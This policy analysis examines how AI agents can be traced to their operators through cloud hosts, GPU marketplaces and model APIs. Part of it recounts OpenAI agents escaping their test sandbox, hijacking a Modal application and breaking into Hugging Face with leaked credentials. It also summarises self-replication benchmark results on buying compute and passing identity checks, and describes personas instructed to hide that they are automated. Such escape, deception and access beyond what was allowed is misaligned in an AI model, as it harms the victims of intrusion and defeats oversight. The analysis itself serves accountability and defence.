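Correct flags: 1,000 × 0.95 = 950

False alarms: 9,999,000 × 0.01 ≈ 100,000

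Share of flags that are correct: 950 ÷ 100,940 ≈ 0.9%

Fewer than one flag in a hundred would point to an unidentified agent, and most of the customers investigated would be running something harmless. At ten minutes per flag, checking them all would take one person more than eight years of full-time work.

The share of a classifier's flags that are correct depends heavily on the mix of workloads. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier detected 98.9 percent of training runs and had a false-alarm rate of 3.06 percent. About 97 percent of its flags were correct, but 867 of the 1,404 runs in their data were training. An agent classifier with the same error rates, applied to the same 10 million workloads, would produce 989 correct flags and about 306,000 false alarms, so about one flag in 310 would be correct.

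Heim and colleagues warned that even a 5 percent error rate may be too high when a false alarm could lead a provider to report an innocent customer to a regulator. They suggested classifying only the workloads on hardware large enough for frontier AI, asking those customers to declare what they were doing, and following up on doubtful cases. A host looking for a harness cannot narrow its search this way because small servers make up so much of its business. It could make the classifier stricter, but it would then miss more agents. For half the flags to be correct at the same detection rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 10,000.

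A complaint narrows the search much more effectively. If a seller's complaint leads to a group of forty workloads, exactly one of which is the agent, the same classifier would produce on average 0.95 correct flags and 0.39 false alarms, so about seven flags in ten would be correct. Classification is therefore a poor way to search a whole cloud but a reasonable way to follow up a complaint, provided the host can first trace the complaint to a small group of workloads.

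### From an address to a customer

A host can trace a complaint most easily if the server has its own public IP address. Often, though, many servers share one public address through a gateway, which gives each connection a port number to distinguish it. To trace a message, the host then needs the gateway's log, and the website must have recorded the port and exact time as well as the address. Many websites record only the address and an approximate time.

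The address still leads to one account if a single customer uses the gateway, but the address alone may lead to thousands if the host runs the gateway for many customers. The customer can also send the agent's traffic through a virtual private network (VPN). The website then receives the traffic from the VPN company's address, and the seller's complaint never reaches the cloud company.

When a server is resold, the host's records name only the reseller, so identifying the customer depends on the reseller's records. Commerce's 2024 proposal called for foreign resellers to check customers' identities, but a passport copy is of little use unless the reseller also recorded which customer had which server on the day in question. An investigator may have to request that record in another country.

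If the host's customer is a business that runs agents for its own clients, any further search depends on that business's logs, which outsiders can't normally obtain. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of what investigators can learn from public information, finds "no realistic detection surface" for agents that an organisation runs in the cloud for its own use, unless something leaks or the organisation misconfigures its systems.

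Confidential computing encrypts a server's memory, so the host cannot read a copy of it. Without that encryption, a host with a legal order could copy the memory and perhaps work out which of forty agent instances had written to the seller. The host would still know the account, the address, the volume of traffic and the power its machines draw, so confidential computing does little to stop it from tracing a message to an account.

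Heim and colleagues suggest that confidential computing could help regulators, because a customer could use it to prove something about a workload without revealing the rest. This relies on attestation, in which the chip signs a statement about the software it has loaded. A customer could show, for instance, that a server runs a well-known harness with its activity log switched on. The statement would not reveal what the agent is for, because the same software can run an honest buying agent or a swindling one, depending on the goal it receives later as text.

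### A signed identity from the host

Instead of searching for agents, a host could give them a credential to show to others. The host would issue a signed workload identity and leave the harness to attach it. Amazon, Google and Microsoft already offer virtual servers signed identity documents, which programs can use to prove to other services where they are running. For the laptop buyer's agent, the procedure might be:

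1. The harness asks the host for a credential and names the trading site as the recipient.
2. The host establishes which virtual server sent the request. It signs a short statement containing the server's identifier, a code for the customer's account, the name of the trading site and an expiry time.
3. The harness sends the statement along with its message to the seller.
4. The trading site checks the signature with the host's public key. If the seller complains, the site forwards the statement to the host, which looks up the account.

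The statement arrives with the message and identifies the server directly, so shared addresses no longer matter. The trading site never learns the buyer's name. If the host uses a different code for each website, the websites can't combine their records to track a customer.

The signature proves that the host recently issued the statement to a server belonging to a particular account, for use at a particular site. It doesn't prove that the server runs an agent, since a server running an ordinary web shop could obtain the same kind of statement. If forty agents share the server, all forty can use the statement. The host could issue a separate identity for each program, but the customer would still decide which agent receives which identity.

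The signature is equally valid whether the host has checked a customer's passport or accepted an invented name, so a trading site would have to know how each host checks its customers.

A valid statement does not prove that the message came from the server. The customer could copy the statement to a laptop at home and use it there until it expires. A host can make this harder by tying the statement to a secret key that stays on the server and requiring a fresh signature for every message. But the customer could still have the server sign messages for the laptop to send. Chan and colleagues identified this kind of lending as a weakness of labels in general.

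Honest operators have reasons to take part, since a website may give their agents better access and can contact the operators quickly if an agent malfunctions or someone hijacks it. A swindler would omit the statement, just as they would omit the signed credentials that South and colleagues propose. Websites would still have to tell agents from people before they could turn the swindler's agent away.

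### How investigators traced OpenAI's agents in July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped their test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On the way, they took over a program running on Modal, a cloud platform. The companies' accounts of the incident show which records helped to identify the agents' operator.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents were working on a set of difficult hacking exercises in an environment that should have had no internet access. By 8 July they had found a way onto the internet. On 9 July, one of them looked for solutions in an application that a Modal customer had put online for a similar set of exercises. It found nothing useful, but it gained control of the application's sandbox, an isolated space for running code, and kept it as a base for later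 attacks. The intrusion into Hugging Face's servers began on 11 July.

Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports that a monitoring system that uses language models to sort security alerts had detected it earlier that week. The company then used its own AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. It concluded that an autonomous agent system had carried out the attack, but it did not know which model was involved. Hugging Face's detailed record of what the attacker did inside its systems was far more informative than a host's traffic records, but it still did not identify the agent's operator.

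OpenAI did not yet know that the agents were its own. According to its August technical report, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to ask whether the attack had affected its data. On 19 July a monitoring tool detected unusual activity in OpenAI's research network, which at first seemed unrelated.

The connection emerged on 20 July, when OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored in an account at another company, which the report doesn't name. When OpenAI warned Hugging Face, it learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials because of the attack. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI made its involvement public the next day.

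Linking the agents to OpenAI took eleven days from the takeover of the Modal application, four days from Hugging Face's public disclosure, and one day from OpenAI's internal alert. OpenAI had an earlier chance to intervene on 27 June, when its staff traced suspicious network activity to the same set of exercises but decided that they did not need to stop the test. Linking the agents to OpenAI also depended on the company's cooperation. It preserved the agents' files and approached Hugging Face on its own initiative, which a criminal operator would not have done.

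Modal's part became public a week later. Hugging Face published a technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. The next day, Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026) reported that, according to Modal's chief technology officer, Akshat Bubna, a customer had left an application open, letting anyone on the internet run code in it. Modal's *A note on the Hugging Face agent incident* adds that the customer had designed the application to run code submitted by strangers. The agent stayed inside that customer's container and did not compromise Modal's platform or its other customers' workloads.

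If Modal had checked this customer's passport, investigators would have been led to the application's owner, who had not sent the agents. A signed workload identity might have led Hugging Face to Modal and the owner sooner, but not to OpenAI. A log of incoming connections to the application could have been more useful. OpenAI's report says the agent reached the application through a service on OpenAI's own network, so the log might have contained an OpenAI address.

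The agents also used other people's accounts. OpenAI (2026) said in a 28 July update to its first statement on the incident that the agents had found publicly exposed passwords or keys and used them to enter four accounts on four services. They used one account to relay outgoing traffic and another to store data. The customer record for each account would have named the person whose credentials had leaked.

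## GPU rental marketplaces and agents that rent their own machines

A large cloud company owns its machines, rents them out and bills for them, so it holds all the customer records. In arrangement B, the laptop buyer can instead use a GPU rental marketplace, a site that matches owners of graphics processors with people who want to rent them by the hour. The owner may be a data center or an individual with one gaming PC.

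### From listing to payment

On Vast.ai, one of these marketplaces, a rental goes through five steps:

1. The owner signs up, completes identity verification and accepts a hosting agreement, according to Vast.ai's *Turn Idle GPUs Into Revenue*.
2. The owner installs Vast.ai's software, sets a price and lists the machine. One machine can carry several offers, each for some of its GPUs.
3. The renter filters the offers by GPU, location, price and reliability, and accepts one. This creates a rental contract between renter and owner.
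4. The machine starts a container, an isolated environment with its own files and programs. The renter connects to it over the internet and installs a model, and perhaps a harness.
5. Vast.ai deducts the price from the renter's prepaid credit, second by second, and pays the owner after taking a commission.

The cheapest contracts are interruptible. Renters bid for the machine, and a higher bid can pause someone else's container. A pause would be a nuisance for a busy website but hardly matters to an agent that spends most of its day waiting for replies to its messages.

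This arrangement splits the information a cloud company would have between Vast.ai and the machine's owner. Vast.ai has the renter's account but does not own the machine. The owner can normally look inside the renter's container, because the container shares the machine's operating system. But the owner doesn't need the renter's name, since Vast.ai handles billing and support. *ClusterMAX 2.0*, a rating of GPU clouds by the research firm SemiAnalysis, found that Vast.ai generally shows renters only where a machine is, not who supplies it.

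Tracing a message also takes an extra step. Vast.ai requires each machine to have a public IP address that the internet provider does not share among its customers. If the buyer's harness runs in the container, its messages normally leave through the owner's connection. A seller's complaint would then lead to the owner, who may be a private person who doesn't know the buyer. The owner can refer the investigator to Vast.ai, whose billing records should show who was renting the machine then. If several renters were sharing the machine, telling them apart would require a connection log, as with a shared gateway.

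### What platforms ask of renters and owners

Renters can often start with an email address and a few dollars. According to Clore.ai's *FAQ*, customers sign up with an email address and password, then deposit cryptocurrency. Spheron requires a verified email address and a minimum deposit. Vast.ai's *Billing* and Runpod's *Billing overview* describe prepaid credit that customers can buy by card or with cryptocurrency. Runpod's page mentions KYC only for customers paying with cryptocurrency, who must complete any required verification before their first payment. Latitude.sh, a small cloud company, lets new customers either show identification or pay in advance.

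| Company | What the renter supplies | Deposits and spending limits |
|---|---|---|
| Clore.ai | Email address; cryptocurrency | No strict minimum |
| Vast.ai | Card or cryptocurrency payment | $5 minimum deposit |
| Runpod | Card payment, or cryptocurrency after any required KYC | $10 to start; default limit of $80 an hour |
| Spheron | Verified email address; card or cryptocurrency payment | Minimum $15 by card or $50 by cryptocurrency; maximum $5,000 |
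| Latitude.sh | Valid card, plus a government ID or $100 in credit | $100 limit on new hourly accounts, later $500 |

Higher spending does not automatically lead to an identity check. Runpod raises a customer's limit over time based on account history, and Latitude.sh raises it after consistent payments. Customers who want more than that have to contact the company, and Runpod asks them to describe what they are doing.

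Latitude.sh accepts a $100 deposit in place of a passport. Spheron requires a larger deposit from customers who pay in cryptocurrency, and Runpod requires users of prepaid cards to deposit at least $100 at a time. These terms suit a company that worries about fraud and unpaid bills, but such a company has little commercial reason to find out who sent the money once it has arrived.

Some companies are stricter. Database Mart's *Account Verification* describes manual reviews and additional KYC requirements at a small American hosting company. MicroDC's *Terms of Service* (2026) requires both renters and machine owners on its little-known platform to upload a government ID and pass a liveness check, which tests whether a real person is in front of the camera. A GPU rental company can therefore fully identify its renters, although MicroDC's example does not show that a large marketplace could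 do so without losing customers.

Owners face closer checks than renters. Vast.ai verifies owners' identities, and Runpod required KYC from every owner in its Community Cloud, a programme for independently owned machines that it has since closed to new owners. A platform has good reason to check owners, since it pays them and places other people's programs and data on their machines. Owners are also far fewer, with Vast.ai advertising hundreds of them and more than 120,000 users.

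Renters also have a duty under sanctions law, which they can satisfy with a statement. According to ConductAtlas' *Export Controls and Sanctions Compliance*, an analysis of Runpod's terms, users must declare that they are not on a US sanctions list or located in an embargoed country such as Iran or North Korea. Runpod can close an account over a false declaration, but the declaration doesn't establish who the user is.

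### What arrangement B costs

Owners set their own prices, which vary with the GPU and the type of contract. Clore.ai recommends a first deposit of $5 to $10 and says that this pays for several hours on a budget GPU, which suggests a price of roughly one or two dollars an hour. At those prices, the laptop buyer would pay:

| Use of one budget GPU | At $1 an hour | At $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| One full day | $24 | $48 |
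| Thirty days without a break | $720 | $1,440 |
| Thirty days, one hour a day | $30 | $60 |

Storage adds little to the cost. At Runpod's rates, keeping 50 gigabytes of model files on a running machine costs $5 a month, or $10 if the machine is stopped. A larger model would need a more expensive machine, but the buyer could save money by running the harness on a small computer and starting the GPU only when sellers have replied.

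Egan and Heim had in mind training runs that cost about $50 million, almost 70,000 times what the buyer would pay for a month of continuous use at $1 an hour. To identify him on his first day, a marketplace would have to check customers before they had spent $24, which in practice means nearly everyone. Runpod's default spending limit is far higher, at $1,920 a day, enough to run forty GPUs around the clock at $2 an hour.

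### Who the provider is

A duty on "the provider" is easy to assign when one company owns the machine and bills the customer. In a marketplace, at least two parties could be the provider, the machine's owner and the marketplace operator. The Department of Commerce's 2024 proposal, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*, defines a provider as any US person who offers an infrastructure product, and a person can be an individual.

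Suppose a man in Ohio lists his gaming PC on an American marketplace. He appears to be a provider under the proposal's definition, because he offers processing power on which strangers can run software of their choice. If so, he would have had to identify his foreign renters, even though he doesn't know who his renters are. The i2Coalition (2024), an industry group, objected that the definition ignored who has access to customer information.

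The platform has that information but can deny that it is the provider. ConductAtlas' *Community Cloud No-Warranty and No-Support Disclaimer* quotes Runpod's terms, which call the company "only the venue to connect Hosts [machine owners] with consumers". San Francisco Compute's terms likewise describe an online marketplace that lists offers to buy and sell GPU time. A platform could compare itself to a domain name registrar. The 2024 proposal excludes domain registration because the registrar supplies no processing, storage or networking.

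This comparison is weak for a platform that does more than display advertisements. Vast.ai connects the machines to the marketplace through its software, schedules jobs and collects the money. It also sells a serverless service, which chooses machines for the customer and distributes requests among them. The proposal would probably cover this service, because it includes managed products, where the provider handles some configuration or maintenance. An ordinary rental, in which the contract is between the renter and the owner, is harder to classify.

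The proposal's rules on resellers do not settle the matter, because the owners on a marketplace rent out their own machines instead of subletting the platform's. Whether anyone would have had to identify a foreign renter therefore depends on where the parties are and how a regulator classifies the platform:

| Machine owner | Platform | If the platform only matches the parties | If the platform offers the computing |
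|---|---|---|---|
| American | American | Owner | Owner and platform |
| Foreign, abroad | American | Nobody | Platform |
| American | Foreign | Owner | Owner |
| Foreign, abroad | Foreign | Nobody | Nobody |

The classification matters most when a foreign owner rents out machines through an American platform, because no one checks the renter if the platform counts only as a venue. An American platform might also move its marketplace to a foreign subsidiary, since the proposal does not count such subsidiaries as providers.

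A clearer rule would place the duty on whoever opens the renter's account and takes the payment. Owners could rely on the platform's checks, much as the proposal let American resellers adopt a provider's identification program. The platform would also have to record which renter had which machine and when.

### An agent with its operator's credentials

An agent can rent machines itself if its operator gives it access to an account. In May 2026, one did so on Amazon Web Services (AWS) and ran up a bill of $6,531.30.

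The agent was trying to join DN42, a network on which hobbyists practise running internet infrastructure. Lan Tian (2026), in *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42*, reproduces the agent's request, posted on 9 May under the username JertLinc3522. In it, the agent said that it was an AI agent, that its user, JertLinc, wanted an index of the network, and that the user had given it an AWS key that would expire the following week.

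For this task, the agent chose five large servers, each with 48 virtual processors, along with load balancers and other services. InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026) reports that the agent then applied its setup template several times, which duplicated all of these resources. Members of the DN42 community estimated that a $5-a-month server could have done the job, and the bill would have paid for such a server for more than a century.

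The operator noticed about a day later, when AWS charged the card. The operator announced in a comment on DN42's site that the agent had stopped because of "the cost too high and much charges on card". A Hacker News commenter quotes the operator as arguing that a refund was due because the agent had made the mistake. AWS reduced the bill to $1,894.

Although the agent had selected the machines, AWS had a customer account and a working card to charge. DN42's volunteers knew only a username. An investigator could have traced the servers to the cardholder without establishing which program had ordered them.

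Kelly, writing on a software vendor's blog, points out that the evidence for this case rests on Lan Tian's account and the operator's own statements, because the original forum post requires a login and the message about the bill is missing from the public mailing-list archive.

The account holder is not always responsible for the activity on an account. InfoQ also describes a three-person agency that normally paid AWS $10 to $15 a month. Attackers took access keys from one of its servers and spent $14,000 in a day on calls to Claude models through Amazon's model service. The customer record would have shown the victim's name, as with the accounts that OpenAI's agents entered in July.

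Better access controls would help in both cases. InfoQ recommends short-lived credentials, limits on expensive machines and a separate account for each agent. These measures are meant to contain damage, but with separate accounts, a record that led to an account would also lead to a single agent. AWS can log the launch of a server within minutes, while its billing data can lag by up to a day.

The AWS bill averages about $272 an hour over a day, more than three times the default hourly spending limit on Runpod, a prepaid marketplace. Runpod also stops a customer's machines when the balance reaches zero, unless the customer has set up automatic payments. This protects an operator from an agent's mistakes. But companies that bill afterwards need to identify customers so they can collect debts, and prepayment removes that reason.

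### Agents that open their own accounts

If an agent could open an account without help from its operator, the customer record might not name any real person. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has measured some of the necessary abilities with RepliBench, a benchmark for self-replication, in which an AI system copies itself onto other machines. To do this, a system must get a copy of the model's parameters, obtain computing power, install itself on the new machines and keep its access to them.

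RepliBench's 20 tasks include buying computing power from a cloud provider and passing the KYC checks that financial services require. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* tracks results on 11 of the tasks over time. The success rate rose from less than 5 percent for the best model in early 2023 to more than 60 percent for two leading models by summer 2025.

The best models did well at obtaining computing power and money, but worse at copying themselves onto the machines and staying there. This makes a duty on marketplaces to check identity less reassuring, because the check comes at the stage where the models were strongest. An agent renting a GPU only for an ordinary job doesn't need to complete the later stages.

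The 60 percent figure combines all 11 tasks and is not a pass rate for identity checks. AISI used simplified versions of the tasks in controlled environments, and warns that success on them doesn't guarantee success in reality. It judged that models at the time were unlikely to replicate themselves under real conditions. The results are more than a year old, and today's models would probably score higher.

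KYC tasks are irrelevant on platforms that have no KYC. If a company asks only for an email address and a cryptocurrency deposit, an agent with access to both meets the same conditions as a human customer. An agent also doesn't always need to become a customer. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents obtained a machine by taking over someone else's application, so no host had a chance to check their identity.

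### Whether marketplaces should have to identify renters

The best argument for a duty on marketplaces is that a government would have to deal with only a few platforms. Supervising Vast.ai is much easier than supervising hundreds of owners, many of whom could not run an identification program. Platforms also already have some of the information, such as which account rented which machine, and they or their payment companies know how the customer paid. Vast.ai passes card numbers directly to its payment company, Stripe, so an investigator might have to request them from Stripe.

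Platforms also already screen customers for fraud. Stripe reports that Runpod uses its fraud detection and automatic fingerprinting to prevent disputed card payments and abuse of promotions. Stripe puts Runpod's annual recurring revenue at $120 million, so a platform of this size could probably afford to check identities. That figure doesn't measure profit, though, and smaller competitors may have much less to spend.

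If an identity check costs $2 and the platform keeps a quarter of what renters spend, the platform recovers the cost once a renter has spent $8. A person who deposits $5 and never returns brings in only $1.25, while one who spends $720 in a month brings in $180. The direct cost is therefore a serious objection mainly to checking people who try the service briefly. A platform could postpone the check until they had spent a little more, but this would encourage renters to split their spending across accounts to stay below the threshold, much as bank customers structure deposits to avoid reporting rules.

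Marketplaces could lose more money from customers leaving than they spend on identity checks. When Commerce first consulted on customer identification in 2021, commenters said that providers normally asked for an email address and a payment method, and that new requirements would be a burden. Some said that malicious customers would manage to avoid verification. Others feared that the threat of restrictions on foreign accounts would drive business to companies abroad. These comments concerned cloud infrastructure in general, but the last one applies especially to marketplaces, because renters pay in small amounts and sign no long contract, so they can easily move a container to another platform.

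A duty on the larger marketplaces would still help in many ordinary investigations, because many people who misuse a rented machine take no special care to hide. It would also let honest machine owners show that a fraudulent message came from their renter. Its effect on determined swindlers depends on how many platforms it doesn't cover, and the smallest platforms need little more than a website, some software and a few willing machine owners.

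## Companies that serve models over an API

In arrangement A, the laptop buyer can pay an inference host instead of renting a GPU. An inference host is a company that runs models on its own or rented machines and sells the output over an API. It receives the agent's goal, its list of tools and its conversations with sellers, and can read them all unless it uses confidential computing, whereas a server company can only guess from traffic patterns whether a customer runs an agent.

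### What each company can log

Suppose a seller has just offered a laptop for $180. The harness adds the offer to its record and sends the text to the model company with an API key, which the company matches to an account. The model replies with a tool call, a short piece of structured text. It might consist of the tool's name, "send_message", a listing number and the words "Would you take $150?" The harness then sends the message to the trading site from the rented server. Each company can log a different part of this exchange:

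| Company | What it can log |
|---|---|
| Model company | The account, the time, the address of the server, the full request and the model's reply |
| Server company | The time, size and destination of each connection |
| Trading site | The buyer's username, the address of the server and the message |

The model company can usually recognise an agent because its requests include a list of tools and a growing record of actions and results. A program that translates product descriptions, for example, sends neither. The text of the requests often reveals the agent's purpose too, since the harness has to tell the model what to do.

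Investigators can also use the text of a message to trace it without an IP address. If a seller complains and quotes the message, the model company can search its stored replies for the same words and find the account, even if the buyer hid his server behind a VPN. But someone first has to work out which company's model wrote the message, and the search fails if the harness reworded it before sending.

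It also fails if the company has deleted the reply. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reports that OpenAI keeps logs for 30 days and offers a zero-retention option. With zero retention, a company can still screen a request while processing it, but it has only billing records to consult when a complaint arrives a week later.

A tool call doesn't show where the action went. The buyer chose the name "send_message", and his harness determines whether the message goes to a trading site, a dating app or a test program that imitates a seller. The model company can often infer the website from a link or from the seller's answer. It has a record of the connection only if it also runs the tool, such as a web browser on its own machines.

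### Closed models, open-weight models and routers

Developers of closed models keep the parameters secret, so customers have to buy access from the developer or from a cloud company licensed to sell it, such as Amazon, which sells access to Anthropic's Claude. If the developer and the licensed cloud companies all ban a customer, that customer has no legitimate way to use the model.

Open-weight models have no such single source. Dozens of hosts can download the same model and sell access to it, and a customer can switch between them by changing a web address and a key in the harness's settings. A host that asked every customer for a passport would risk losing them to a rival that sells the same model. It also gains less from banning anyone, because the banned customer can resume work through another host within minutes.

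Many customers reach hosts through an aggregator such as OpenRouter, which forwards each request. A host may receive thousands of people's prompts under the aggregator's account. It can read an agent's instructions but can't tell whose agent it is unless the aggregator passes on an identifier for each user. Closing the account would cut off everyone who reaches the host through it.

If only hosts had to identify their customers, they would therefore often record just the router's name. The duty would have to cover routers too, since they know their own customers and can record which of them sent each request, much as Commerce's 2024 proposal covered foreign resellers of servers. Routers also complicate record-keeping, because each host and sales channel can have its own rules on how long to keep data.

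The host itself is sometimes anonymous. *Auditing Anonymous AI Models* (2026) describes a model called Ox Alpha, which appeared on OpenRouter on 20 August 2026 with no named vendor. Customers could send it prompts without knowing who would receive them. Because the model was free, they could also use it without creating a payment record.

### Who has to show identification

Customer checks for training apply to a few large customers with long-running jobs. Ansari points out that at the inference stage, companies receive a high volume of small requests, many of them generated by programs. Companies could still check each account once, but OpenAI and Anthropic ask only some customers for identification.

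OpenAI introduced its Verified Organization process in April 2025. Customers who showed a government ID gained access to advanced models, and each ID could verify one organisation every 90 days, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025). The current rules, in OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, limit each person to one account or organisation. They also cover business verification, in which OpenAI may check a company's details against official registration or tax records and ask how it intends to use the models.

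Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says the company may check users' identity when they access certain capabilities, during routine "platform integrity checks", or as part of other safety and compliance measures. Its September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, adds that signs of abuse may also trigger a check, such as unauthorised resale or use from an unsupported country like China, Russia or Iran.

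| Check | When it applies | What the customer provides | If the customer does not pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's verification | Before use of certain products, features or models | Government ID and perhaps a selfie, business records, or both | Existing access continues |
| Anthropic's verification | At the triggers above | Government ID and perhaps a live selfie; organisations add their registration details | A ban, if signs of abuse prompted the check |

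When Anthropic changed its privacy policy in June 2026, a spokesperson said the new ID provision applied to a small subset of users whose accounts the company had flagged but not banned, and would give them a way to appeal, according to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026). This is narrower than the requirement described in TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access certain capabilities*, which said Claude users would soon need ID to use the service.

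The laptop buyer may never have to show a passport to either company, because he uses an ordinary model, lives in a supported country and sends a modest number of requests. Microsoft's proposal for customer checks would not require checks on him either.

Anthropic restricts Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview much more tightly and does not offer them to the general public, as its September report notes. According to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), the company has extended Project Glasswing, part of its effort to give defenders the most powerful tools first, to about 150 more organisations. A company can individually vet a few hundred organisations, but not millions of ordinary users.

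Only one misuse case in Anthropic's September report, which covers December 2025 to August 2026, involved Fable or a Mythos-class model, and it was an attempt to copy a model's abilities. This is weak evidence that vetting users prevents misuse. Anyone can use Fable, so its low number of cases must have other causes, such as its stronger safeguards. Mythos has few users, so one would expect few cases anyway.

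Restricted access can also make approved customers a target. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking criminal who wanted an unreleased Claude model. The criminal stole API keys from an AI vendor and then attacked about thirty AI companies in four days. Every attempt to reach the model failed, but the keys worked for other attacks.

### What misuse reports show about detection

OpenAI and Anthropic publish reports on customers they have banned. OpenAI disrupted and reported more than 40 networks between February 2024 and October 2025, according to its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, including only cases with enough detail to study. About two thirds of the account holders had used AI to prepare attacks, for example by writing malware.

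Anthropic found no correlation across the 832 accounts between how dangerous the account holders were and whether they used the API, the coding tool Claude Code or the ordinary chat window. This finding gives no reason to limit an identity duty to API customers.

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists four sources of leads: detection tools, the company's enforcement team, intelligence partners and public information. One of the company's cases began with a tip from INPACT and All Eyes on Wagner, which had been investigating a Russian-backed radio station in the Central African Republic. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes how the company's investigation into AI-generated social media posts led to a Russian campaign built around a self-described expert community in Israel. In such cases the model company needed an outside lead before it could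 make full use of its own records.

The largest published case concerns distillation, which means training one model on another's output. On 30 September 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described an attempt to extract its models' hidden reasoning that had begun in early July. The News International's *ChatGPT under attack?* (2026) reports that the campaign involved more than 15,000 accounts. OpenAI attributed part of the campaign to people linked to the Chinese company Moonshot AI, but CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) notes that OpenAI offered no hard evidence.

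The table compares this case with four from Anthropic's September report and one from OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026).

| Operation | Accounts | What the company published about the people |
|---|---|---|
| Russian propaganda on a Central African radio station (Anthropic) | 1 | A Russian speaker in Bangui, probably the local coordinator of a state-linked influence group |
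| About 70 fake news sites (Anthropic) | 1 | LKM Company, a French advertising agency; its clients remain unknown |
| Hacking from Changsha, China (Anthropic) | Not stated | Two of the operators were undergraduates; one operator was interviewing for a hacking job |
| Romance scam aimed at Indonesian men (OpenAI) | A cluster of ChatGPT accounts and one API customer | Very likely in Cambodia |
| Distillation of Claude (Anthropic) | Nearly 5,000 in one pool, plus a second pool | Operators affiliated with Alibaba |
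| Distillation of OpenAI's models (OpenAI) | More than 15,000 | Some people associated with Moonshot |

Users' messages can identify them better than their account details do. In the romance scam, some users told ChatGPT that they worked in Cambodian scam centres, and a few gave their occupation as "scammer" when asking for tax advice. In another OpenAI case, users posing as a Hong Kong consultancy wrote in the simplified characters of mainland China and worked mainland office hours. A server company would not have had these clues in its records.

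Still, these reports can't show how much of the misuse the companies catch, because they describe selected cases and don't estimate how many were missed. The companies also have an interest in publishing their successes. Most of the findings about people identify only a city, an employer or a country, which is enough to ban accounts but often not enough for a seller to recover his money. The scale of the harm is also uncertain. OpenAI inferred from the scammers' own messages that they were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time, but could not verify this.

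A ban also does not necessarily end an operation. One user with links to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. The user's later status reports suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without it.

### When the prompts look harmless

One of Anthropic's fraud cases involved a group of dating apps on which about three quarters of the profiles were Claude personas. Users bought in-app coins to keep chatting with the personas, which sent about 2.36 million messages in two weeks. The operator instructed Claude never to reveal that the personas were automated and to deflect requests for video calls.

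Anthropic could read all of this, but the instructions looked like those of an ordinary role-play or companion app. Nobody could tell from a single conversation that users were paying to talk to people who didn't exist. To recognise the fraud, an investigator needed to know how the apps presented the personas and charged for them.

The laptop buyer's prompts have the same weakness. An honest buyer and a swindler can ask the model to write identical messages to the same sellers, and the difference may appear only when the payment doesn't arrive. The model company will learn of the missing payment if the harness adds the seller's angry reply to the record, but a swindler can stop the agent before then. Anthropic acknowledges a similar limit for influence operations. It may see a campaign during preparation, but it has to rely on outside sources once the campaign is live.

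### Resold and stolen access

Anthropic does not support customers in China, and proxy services have emerged that get around the restriction by reselling access. They use false identities and stolen or fake payment cards to open thousands of accounts that each look like a separate customer, add stolen API keys, and sell the combined access.

Spreading traffic across many accounts makes it hard to spot by volume. Over ten days, Moonshot sent almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude through a proxy network with 5,380 fraudulent accounts. If the requests were spread evenly, each account carried about six of them a day. Xiaomi's campaign sent some 400,000 requests over 20 days through 1,500 accounts, which on the same assumption is about thirteen a day for each account. An ordinary chatbot user could easily send that many.

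Anthropic looks for such networks by checking metadata for irregular patterns, and it tries to trace groups of accounts to one organisation instead of banning them individually. It has been able to name several large companies this way. But when it banned Alibaba's first pool of accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to the second.

Moonshot's customers thought that its own model, Kimi, was answering. An investigator looking for the operator of a "Kimi" agent would naturally go to Moonshot, although some of the agent's prompts might be in Anthropic's logs under a false name. From prompts like these, Anthropic could still tell that one user was an engineer working on a system for a large Chinese state-owned company and that another probably had links to the Chinese military.

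Resellers also deceive customers by charging for an expensive model and supplying something else. *KBF* (2026) tested 28 services of uncertain origin by asking factual questions that only some models can answer. Seven gave answers inconsistent with the model they claimed to sell, and most of the mismatches involved premium Claude models. *Auditing Anonymous AI Models* cites another audit, in which 45.83 percent of identity checks on such services failed. A model's advertised name therefore doesn't reliably show which company has the logs.

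Stolen keys cause a different problem, because the account belongs to someone else and a passport check would identify the victim of the theft. In spring 2026, a French-speaking hacktivist attacked European political parties and related organisations for a month using only stolen API keys. The hacktivist rotated the keys so that the requests blended in with the owners' normal traffic.

Criminals can also exploit the identity check. The Russian-speaking criminal who wanted the unreleased model ran lookalike verification sites that passed everything a visitor entered to a real service. The visitor completed a genuine check, and the criminal took over the verified session and kept copies of the documents. A service that relied on the check would have the visitor's passport on file for the criminal's account.

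### The privacy objection

Model companies' records are useful to investigators, but they are also unusually personal. People ask models about illnesses, debts and trouble at work, and an agent may have access to their email. Ansari observes that monitoring individual queries intrudes on users far more directly than monitoring training runs. A verified name makes the intrusion worse because it ties years of these questions to a person whom a government or a thief could find.

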